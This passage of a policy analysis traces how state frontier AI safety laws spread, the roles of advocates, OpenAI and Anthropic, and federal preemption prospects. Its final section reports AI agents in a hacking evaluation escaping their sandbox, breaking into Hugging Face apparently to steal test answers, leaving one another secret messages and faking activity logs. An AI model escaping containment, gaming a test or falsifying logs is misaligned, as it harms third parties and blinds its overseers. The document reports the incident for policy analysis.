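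A similar map of the frontier bills would probably have SB 53 at its center. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were the bill's official sources, so even if legislators copied it on their own, as such a map would seem to suggest, they spread some of those groups' work without ever speaking to them. They also spread any cuts California made under pressure from industry.

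Searches for copies of known model bills usually find few. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from business proposals between 1995 and 2013, and that 1,573 of these became law. Those were less than 1 percent of all bills introduced and less than 1 percent of all laws enacted.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 for text from three model bills. They counted a match if at least ten of a model's sentences closely resembled sentences in the bill. Twelve bills matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine matched one reportedly promoted by the human resources company Workday, and four matched one from ALEC. Together, these matches make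 up at most 1.4 percent of the sample. None of the three models was a frontier safety bill, and the search ended before most of the frontier bills existed.

Five bills matched Workday's model in 2024, but only one did in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain the drop. If so, groups have good reason to share their drafts privately, where this kind of search cannot find them.

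Some groups publish templates for state bills. The Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act*, which has blanks for "[relevant state code]", would restrict new AI rules and protect developers from some lawsuits over users' crimes. It also seems to borrow from Texas law, because it makes one offense a "state jail felony", a Texas category. Encode and the Secure AI Project are not known to have published a template for frontier safety bills. The evidence that they had one is wording that the Utah and Nebraska bills share but SB 53 lacks.

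Two advocacy groups working with both parties are a better explanation for that shared wording than party is. The same phrase about model weights also appears in Illinois SB 3261, a Democratic bill. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) did find that Republicans' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled each other. It compared about 500,000 state bills using an algorithm that finds matching passages even when a few words differ.

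Text comparison alone cannot show who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) charts phrases shared between states' guidance on AI in schools and warns that the matches do not imply a direction of influence. Dates and leftover errors can sometimes show the direction of copying, but they do not identify the person who supplied the text.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained reverse federalism in an interview that Politico published on May 20, 2026. Congress was deadlocked, so OpenAI wanted a group of big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". The company had first asked for such a standard at the federal level.

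Lehane said the plan was modeled on the approach to data privacy laws. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and tech lobbyists pushed states to pass nearly identical ones. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's proposals were different because the company was asking for relatively strong rules that could reassure the public.

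The two sets of laws are similar in that people harmed by a frontier model get no new right to sue under the California, New York or Illinois laws. But they began differently. Advocates campaigned for SB 53, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the earlier bill that SB 53 replaced. OpenAI joined a movement that others had started and pushed it toward terms the company could accept.

Others had thought of using state laws as a national standard. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that legislators hoped their frameworks might become de facto national standards if Congress did not act. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC made the same argument to support aligning New York with California.

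OpenAI was probably not following this plan in 2025. According to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*, Lehane sent Newsom a letter that August urging him not to pass regulations that might drive AI startups out of California, though it did not mention SB 53 by name. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, told Politico that the company had consistently worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. He described its approach before Illinois as "extremely reactive and haphazard". Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, but this description is more believable because it makes the company look less powerful.

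Politico reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had "substantial input" into the California and New York laws, which largely reflected the company's preferences. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that his AI decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder". Both may be true, because a governor can take a company's advice on some points without letting it control the bill.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, 2026, Lehane said California, New York and Illinois had aligned on three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Only Illinois requires audits, so he presented the newest requirement as part of a common standard.

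Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Eight days later, Senator Rush proposed independent evaluations in Massachusetts. OpenAI asked for an Illinois-style audit instead. OpenAI called "fragmented oversight" an "unhappy result" in one of its letters, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

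OpenAI has usually resisted a state going beyond existing laws, then accepted the new requirement once it was close to becoming law. In April it backed an Illinois bill that limited lawsuits, and in May it supported the state's SB 315, including the audit requirement. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask legislators to drop the audits and said he was pleasantly surprised. Reverse federalism seems to limit how far one state can get ahead of the others, but the shared standard can still rise.

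### Anthropic's push for stricter laws

Anthropic has asked states to go further. When it endorsed SB 53, while the bill was still before the legislature, it also said that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances. The final act did not give any agency that power. The company later supported audits in Illinois and independent evaluations in Massachusetts. Tokmakov calls this strategy a "ratchet", in which each state exceeds the last.

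Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local policy, told WIRED that the 2025 bills were "a really important start" but that policy had to keep up with AI's capabilities. If models are becoming more dangerous, a standard set in 2025 may soon be too weak, and states with matching laws would all share that weakness. OpenAI argues that varied rules divert resources from safety. Neither company has published evidence showing which effect is larger.

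Tokmakov's account oversimplifies what happened in New York. Anthropic did not push for the strictest bill available in every state, and in June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act for its broad definition of a safety incident, its 72-hour deadline and fines that he thought could hurt smaller companies. He also said that ideally the whole country would have one rule. New York later kept the deadline but narrowed the definition and cut the fines.

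Its federal record is also mixed. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

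Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it will settle for. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

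Anthropic may believe that stricter state laws reduce catastrophic risk, and it may also expect them to cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Either motive would lead it to support the same bills, so we cannot tell from its support which matters more.

### Trade groups and campaign money

Much of the tech industry opposed any state law on frontier AI. Two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2025 that state AI bills could violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause by restricting interstate trade. Trade groups argued against bills in both Democratic and Republican states. They generally won less than they wanted where Democrats controlled the legislature, as in California, New York and Illinois, which all enacted laws.

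The industry has far more money than the advocates. Tech companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025 across all subjects, according to a CalMatters estimate cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska, mostly on a single bill as far as is known. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported record lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, with Anthropic spending $1.6 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

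Companies and their executives also fund super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network funded in part by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million by May 2026 to defeat the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Politico reported that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races.

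Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, promotes state laws as a path to a national standard, while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC that wants Congress to override them. The combination is awkward, but Brockman's donations are not company policy, and Lehane also describes state laws as a substitute until Congress acts, which makes the two efforts easier to reconcile.

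The other side also receives money. Tokmakov describes rival super PAC networks aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI, but gives no totals. Encode's founder said in 2023 that the group's main funders were the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to the Washington Examiner. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

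These sums are poor evidence of who spread the bills. Most of the reported election spending came after California and New York had settled the text of their bills, and money spent against a sponsor may only show that an industry failed to stop the bill. The attacks on Bores could still frighten legislators in other states, but they had no visible effect in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 a week after Politico reported them.

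### What legislators, voters and governors contributed

Several sponsors did not need an outside group to interest them in AI. Wiener, Finegold and Didech all returned to the subject after their first bills failed. Lobbying does not easily explain their persistence, though advocates do look for legislators who already agree with them.

Legislators also have their own contacts in other states, for example through the task force that Fiefia co-chaired. Cunningham has spoken openly of a common standard with California and New York, as one would expect from a legislator borrowing a respected precedent. But this doesn't show that one sponsor sent another a draft, and no such exchange is public.

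Voter demand probably made the bills easier to introduce, but the advocates' polls could not separate support for frontier rules from support for child safety. Voters seem to have wanted lawmakers to do something about AI, which gave advocates and companies a lot of freedom to decide what that should be.

Governors had more control than anyone else over the outcome of bills that reached them. Newsom and Hochul ended up with narrower laws than the bills their legislatures had first passed, while Pritzker accepted SB 315 unchanged. But Governor Cox's support was not enough in Utah, where the legislature did not pass the bill.

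### Who was involved first

Advocates were active by the time several bills were introduced. In California they were official sources of SB 53, and in the three Republican states they had registered lobbyists before the bills appeared. The evidence of early outside help in Michigan is only indirect.

No AI company is known to have been involved that early in those states. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 eight months after its introduction. In Illinois, it backed SB 3261 two months after that bill appeared, then testified for SB 315 two days after Edly-Allen filed the new text. OpenAI also supported SB 315 in May. Lehane said that in California and New York, OpenAI had its greatest success with the governors, at the end of the process.

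Massachusetts is the exception, because Anthropic supported independent evaluations at least four days before Senator Rush offered the fullest version and so could have helped write it. The Secure AI Project's letter to the negotiators came later in the summer. An advocacy group could equally have supplied the language months earlier without leaving a public record.

A company that gets involved late can still be important, because persuading a governor to demand changes can shape a law more than writing the first draft.

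### Without the advocates, or without the companies

An actor's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor. Estimating a company's impact therefore means considering what would have happened without its opposition as well as its support. Anthropic's endorsement may have made a law easier to sign, and OpenAI's lobbying may have made the same law weaker.

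| Case | Without the advocates | Without company and trade-group lobbying | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably still a transparency law, perhaps later or narrower | Probably a stricter law | Moderate |
| New York | Perhaps still a bill from Bores and Gounardes | Probably a law closer to the June text | Low on advocates, moderate on companies |
| Michigan | Probably no frontier bill | Probably still a stalled bill | Moderate |
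| Massachusetts | Still a bill copied from SB 53, but perhaps no evaluation requirement | Same copied bill; evaluations uncertain | High on the copied bill, low on evaluations |
| Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee | Chatbot bills, probably without frontier provisions | Probably still no frontier law | High on advocates, moderate on companies |
| Illinois | Probably a law close to SB 53, perhaps without audits | Probably still a law, with final terms uncertain | Moderate |

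The advocates made the largest difference in the Republican states. Each had legislators interested in child safety, and chatbot bills were spreading without Encode's version, so these states could have taken up chatbot bills without the advocates. Sponsors in three states would have been much less likely to add SB 53's rules on model weights and internal use within weeks of each other. The case that the advocates spread the bills is therefore strong, but the bills in these states got no further than introduction and early votes. Lobbying by fewer companies might have helped the bills in Nebraska or Tennessee, but probably not in Utah, where White House opposition was the main obstacle.

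Some law was likely in California, because Wiener had already carried one frontier bill and Newsom had said that safety protocols must be adopted. The groups probably affected the law's details and kept the issue under discussion after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Without industry lobbying, Newsom might have signed that bill, although his objections to its coverage could have been sincere.

Lehane's account supports the view that laws were coming to the large Democratic states anyway. "I don't think this was a question of whether regulations were going to happen", he told Politico, adding that the question was what kind. He claims only to have shaped the laws, which is less credit than lobbyists usually take. But the remark also partly serves his interest, because it helps him defend his strategy to companies that would rather have no state laws.

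The evidence of company influence is clearest in New York. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, industry groups asked for California's terms, and Hochul then proposed them. She also wanted to avoid a fight with the Trump administration, which could have led her to a similar rewrite, though she would probably have kept more of the original. The advocates' influence is harder to judge because the public record does not show who drafted the RAISE Act. Its list of incidents comes from SB 1047, which Encode had worked on, but Bores's office could have copied the list from the internet.

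In Illinois, Edly-Allen's SB 3312 adapted SB 53 without adding audits, and such a bill would have had a good chance of passing because Democrats controlled both chambers. The advocates' most likely contribution is the audit requirement, but Didech may have wanted one anyway. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic made it easier for Pritzker to sign without seeking changes. If both companies had opposed the bill, he might have negotiated a weaker law, as Hochul did, but the near-unanimous votes would have made a veto harder.

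Who shaped the Massachusetts bill depends on the clause. Finegold and the technology committee would almost certainly have copied California's law without Anthropic, and quite possibly without any advocacy group. But no state had enacted an evaluation requirement, so someone had to propose it, and Anthropic and the Secure AI Project are both plausible candidates.

### The missing documents

The most useful evidence would be the first text that each sponsor gave to the legislature's lawyers, with its date and any comments. Finding a common draft from Encode or the Secure AI Project in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee would confirm what the shared wording suggests. Emails from before the groups registered as lobbyists could show whether Fiefia, Storer and Yager asked the groups for help or the groups approached them.

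For New York, the important records are messages between Hochul's office, OpenAI and Tech:NYC in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's role was probably decisive if it requested particular edits that then appeared in Hochul's draft. If her staff chose SB 53 as the basis before the company contacted them, Lehane has taken too much credit. Records from the Massachusetts Senate could show whether Anthropic supplied the evaluation language or only endorsed it.

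The matching definitions of "critical risk" in Illinois HB 3506 and the early SB 53 may come from an unpublished draft, which could change the account of where the bills began. If an advocacy group wrote that draft and gave it to both sponsors' offices, the group was already spreading frontier bills before California had a law to copy.

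## What federal preemption could remove

As of early December 2026, the federal government had not removed any part of the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. The Trump administration has targeted state AI laws with a lawsuit, funding threats and planned agency rules, and members of both parties have drafted bills that would override some of them. An act of Congress would be the surest way to remove all three frontier laws at once, but the main bills before Congress in December would leave stricter state laws in force.

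### What Trump's order could and could not do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order did not override any state law. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but an executive order only instructs the executive branch. Displacing SB 53 would require a statute from Congress or an agency rule issued under power that Congress had granted. Trump in effect accepted this limit when he also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

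The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may make developers disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. Frontier laws do not regulate a model's answers, so they could most easily fall into the disclosure category.

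Seven weeks after its deadline, the Commerce Department had still not released its list of state laws, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). States whose laws appear on the list would lose some federal broadband money, though not the part that pays for building networks. Once the list is published, the Federal Communications Commission has 90 days to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

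Such a standard would be the order's most direct threat to laws like SB 53. But the commission would have to show that communications statutes give it power over how AI companies report safety risks, and a court could easily disagree. The order also asks the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement, but only on laws that require AI models to alter their outputs.

Agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state could then qualify by having no conflicting AI law, or by promising not to enforce one while it received the money. That promise would leave a frontier law in place but remove most of its force, because only state officials can fine companies under these laws.

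Courts generally expect a grant's conditions to relate to its purpose. The order requires Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, apparently to prepare for a challenge on that point. But the link between rural internet service and a published safety framework is weak. In June 2026 the law firm Akerman still described the broadband condition as a possibility that officials had "floated". White House officials have achieved more through informal pressure, which helped stop Utah's frontier bill and narrow Tennessee's.

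### The Colorado case

The Justice Department is known to have joined only one lawsuit against a state AI law, and that law addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied people equal protection. The department moved to join the case on April 24.

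The department used only the equal protection argument. It claimed that the law compelled discrimination, because companies could be liable when a system merely had unequal effects on different groups. It also claimed that the law authorized discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity. Trump's order had listed interstate commerce as the first ground for lawsuits, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states.

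The department's argument would not work against the frontier laws, because they don't deal with race, sex or other protected characteristics. To challenge SB 53, the department would need one of xAI's other claims or a new one.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the state's AI law against xAI until a court ruled on a request to block it. Before the court ruled, the state repealed the law, which had not yet taken effect, and enacted a scaled-down version that begins in January 2027. Akerman thinks this might have happened without the lawsuit, because Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law from the start and industry pressure had been building for years. Illinois is less likely to back down, since Pritzker was enthusiastic about SB 315 and no House member voted against it.

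No lawsuit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws was publicly known by early December. The closest case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was still pending in April. A win for xAI on free speech grounds would make other disclosure laws more vulnerable. Akerman lists xAI among the companies SB 315 covers, so xAI could plausibly bring the first challenge to a frontier law.

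### Free speech and interstate commerce

Governments usually cannot force people to speak, but courts give them more room to make businesses disclose facts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing consumer deception. NetChoice has argued that safety plans do not qualify because they contain opinions.

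The best precedent for that argument is a Ninth Circuit decision on AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to describe their content policies. The court objected that the law made companies reveal their opinions on contentious questions, such as what counts as hate speech. Akerman replies that SB 315 asks companies to describe their own procedures, their auditors' findings and incidents that have happened. Akerman adds that nobody seems to dispute that having a policy on catastrophic risk is important.

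This reply works better for some duties than for others. The theft of a model's weights is a matter of fact, but a company's estimate of its model's catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, and experts disagree about such estimates. A court might therefore strike down the duty to publish risk assessments but leave incident reporting in place. The *Zauderer* test also refers to deceiving consumers, while the frontier laws are about public safety. Some appeals courts, however, have applied the test to other purposes.

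The other main argument comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from the clause that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. A developer can't realistically train a separate model for Illinois, so a challenger could argue that Illinois is setting rules for the whole country.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all of that pork. It also urged courts to use "extreme caution" before striking down state laws that do not discriminate against outsiders.

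Akerman expects SB 315 to survive for similar reasons. The law treats Illinois and out-of-state companies alike, places its main burdens on the largest developers and serves a strong interest in preventing mass deaths. The three states' laws are also similar enough that a company can reuse much of its paperwork. A challenger would have a better case against the independent evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, which no other state requires.

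Akerman also considers a claim that terms such as "materially contribute" are too vague, but courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. The firm did not expect courts to look seriously at SB 315 until mid-to-late 2027, because its main duties begin in 2028. A challenger could contest SB 53 sooner, because it has been in force since January 2026 and uses most of the same language.

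### The June draft and its three-year override

Congress could make most of these legal questions irrelevant by overriding the state laws. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A moratorium suspends state power without requiring a federal standard, whereas preemption replaces state law with federal law (Center for American Progress, 2025).

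Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March 2026 that would have overridden at least some state AI laws. House Democrats introduced an opposing bill the same day, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It was the first proposal to combine preemption with detailed frontier rules and support from both parties. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

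The June draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment. Laws that apply to businesses in general would survive, as would the right to sue under common law.

The Future of Privacy Forum expected the override to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. A frontier AI framework describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is very close to the draft's definition of development. The Illinois audit is tied to that framework, so the override would probably have removed both. Requirements to report incidents involving released models would have been more likely to survive.

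Internal use is harder to classify. The draft's section on state laws defines deployment as making a model available for use, without requiring the users to be outside the company. A state could argue that a model is already deployed once the developer's own staff use it every day. If a court agreed, states could keep their rules on internal use, which are among the most distinctive parts of SB 53.

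The override would have reached beyond the frontier laws. Trahan's office said the override would block California's training data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A state requirement for a chatbot child protection plan would have been more likely to survive, because it concerns a product that is already public, but a rule requiring changes to the chatbot's training might have been blocked.

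In exchange, the June draft offered federal rules that the Institute for Law & AI compares to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Some were stricter than any state's:

- Theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Federally licensed auditors would examine large frontier developers every six months and judge whether their precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company kept its promises.
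- Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a company that refused an audit for 100 days would risk $100 million.

State attorneys general could also have opted to receive the audit reports and sue under the federal audit rules.

The draft also lacked other state protections. It would not have required developers to file ownership statements or run an anonymous channel for employees. Its list of incidents left out cases of models deceiving their developers. After a catastrophe, victims could have sued a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct, even if state law allowed other claims.

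The federal audits and the ban on state laws would both have expired after three years. If Congress had renewed neither, the states could have brought their laws back, but companies would have spent three years without following them.

The Washington Examiner reported opposition to the bargain from industry, civil society and labor. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

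### From a ban on state laws to a federal minimum

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override after seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the new version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

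Whether the existing laws survived could have depended on the meaning of "new". SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might have survived if it meant obligations adopted after the federal act, but Massachusetts would have lost the chance to require evaluations unless it acted first. If "new" meant anything beyond the federal rules, the existing laws would have been at risk too.

The drafters also borrowed from the states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes auditors' qualifications in nearly the same words as SB 315, which Pritzker had signed 17 days before the bill was introduced. The July bill also restored SB 53's rule that a catastrophe must come from a single incident and its duty to report models that deceive their developers, both of which the June draft had dropped.

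OpenAI and Anthropic have also wanted a federal standard. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's leaked October draft would have overridden some state laws, and that the company called the wording "not precise enough" after criticism.

By December, the leading proposals had changed direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

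| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Who would check the companies | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would suspend most state AI laws, at first for ten years | Nobody | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would override rules on model development for three years | Licensed private auditors | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar "new substantive obligations" | Private auditors, with stricter reviews for the largest companies | Introduced, then revised |
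| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Would override some state laws | Outside evaluators | Company promised changes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger laws standing | Independent verification organizations | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws standing | Independent verification organizations | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger laws standing | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

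The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the act's outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Nine months earlier, White House officials had fought a much milder bill in Utah. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision, though she said they were still talking.

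The December proposals treat federal law as a minimum that states may exceed. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model. That law gives states less freedom than the comparison suggests, because only California may set its own emissions standards for new cars, which other states may then copy.

A federal minimum that let states keep stronger laws would still cause disputes, because it is hard to judge which law is stronger when they differ in several ways. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident but does not require them to report a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody. A federal law that covered such thefts but allowed 15 days for reporting would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Courts might have to compare the laws clause by clause.

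Supporters of preemption think a federal minimum would defeat the purpose of a federal law. In October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, that a federal framework must be a "unifying, preemptive statute". A minimum would leave companies with several sets of rules, though the three existing state laws mostly repeat one another.

The state laws would also remain important for some time after a federal bill passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, those parts would not start until July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit requirement begins.

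### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their leaders will then decide which bills reach a vote, so Congress is now much less likely to pass a broad ban on state AI laws that offers little federal regulation in their place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

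President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, so he could demand preemption in return for his signature. Some Democrats might agree, since Trahan helped write the June draft. Sponsors can easily promise to leave state laws alone before negotiations begin, but they may give that up to get stronger federal rules. Congress could therefore still preempt state laws narrowly and temporarily in exchange for mandatory outside checks.

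Any bill that does not pass by early January dies with the current Congress. Republicans could still attach preemption to urgent legislation before then, as they tried to do in 2025, but the Senate rejected that attempt 99 to 1. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the near term, the three frontier laws will most likely stay in force because Congress and the president cannot agree.

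The midterms did not change the administration's power to sue states or withhold discretionary grants. But the White House has moved closer to the states' position on outside checks. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. That would make it awkward for the Justice Department to argue that Illinois imposes an intolerable burden by requiring something similar from 2028.

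### How state laws can give way voluntarily

All three states have planned for a federal standard through federal-equivalence clauses. Unlike preemption, these clauses let a state agency decide whether the federal rule is good enough.

The California and New York clauses cover only incident reports, so they would leave most of each law in place. The Illinois clause could go much further. According to Akerman, the state's emergency agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as "substantially equivalent" to SB 315, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with the Illinois act. To qualify, the federal standard must have equivalent incident reporting, treat catastrophic risk similarly and require independent third-party audits. A federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify because it would have no audit requirement. A federal standard with much weaker audits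 than Illinois requires might not qualify either, since the standard as a whole has to be substantially equivalent.

The July FRONTIER Act would probably have met the audit condition because it borrowed so much of the Illinois wording. The June draft's twice-yearly audits were stricter than those in Illinois, but its deadline for reporting most incidents was 15 days, much longer than the state's 72 hours. The agency would have had to decide whether a broader list of incidents made up for slower reports. The SI Force's demand for auditors would be enough only if it came with equivalent rules on incidents and catastrophic risk.

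If Illinois deferred to a designated federal standard, a company that broke the standard would also still violate Illinois law. The state's Attorney General could therefore enforce the standard even if federal officials chose not to. Preemption could remove that power, which gives Illinois a reason to prefer its own clause to even a strict federal law that overrides state law.

The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December proposals, might not meet the audit condition. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but government employees may not count as independent third parties. Unless the final bill also required private audits, companies could face the toughest federal checks yet proposed and still need a separate auditor for Illinois.

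## What each additional state law is worth

California, New York and Illinois regulate largely the same few companies, so a fourth state with a frontier AI law would bring in almost nobody new. Its law could still add something in four ways:

- It could create a duty that no other state imposes, as Illinois did with audits.
- It could give a second attorney general the power to act if California's does not, or if a court strikes down SB 53.
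- It could change what Congress writes into a federal law.
- It could show which rules work.

A close copy of SB 53 mainly adds a second enforcer. A law with a new duty could be worth much more if the duty makes companies disclose something they otherwise would not.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an incident at OpenAI tested it that summer. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently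 to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

California did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the difficulty lies in SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the attack qualified, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.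 The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation.

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI could still argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

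New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their laws would have left the same doubt. A state that copies the definition is no better able to catch what California missed.

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The public does not know whether OpenAI reported any of them under SB 53, because incident reports are confidential and the first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can see more, though their copies may be redacted.

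Legislators do not seem much better informed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

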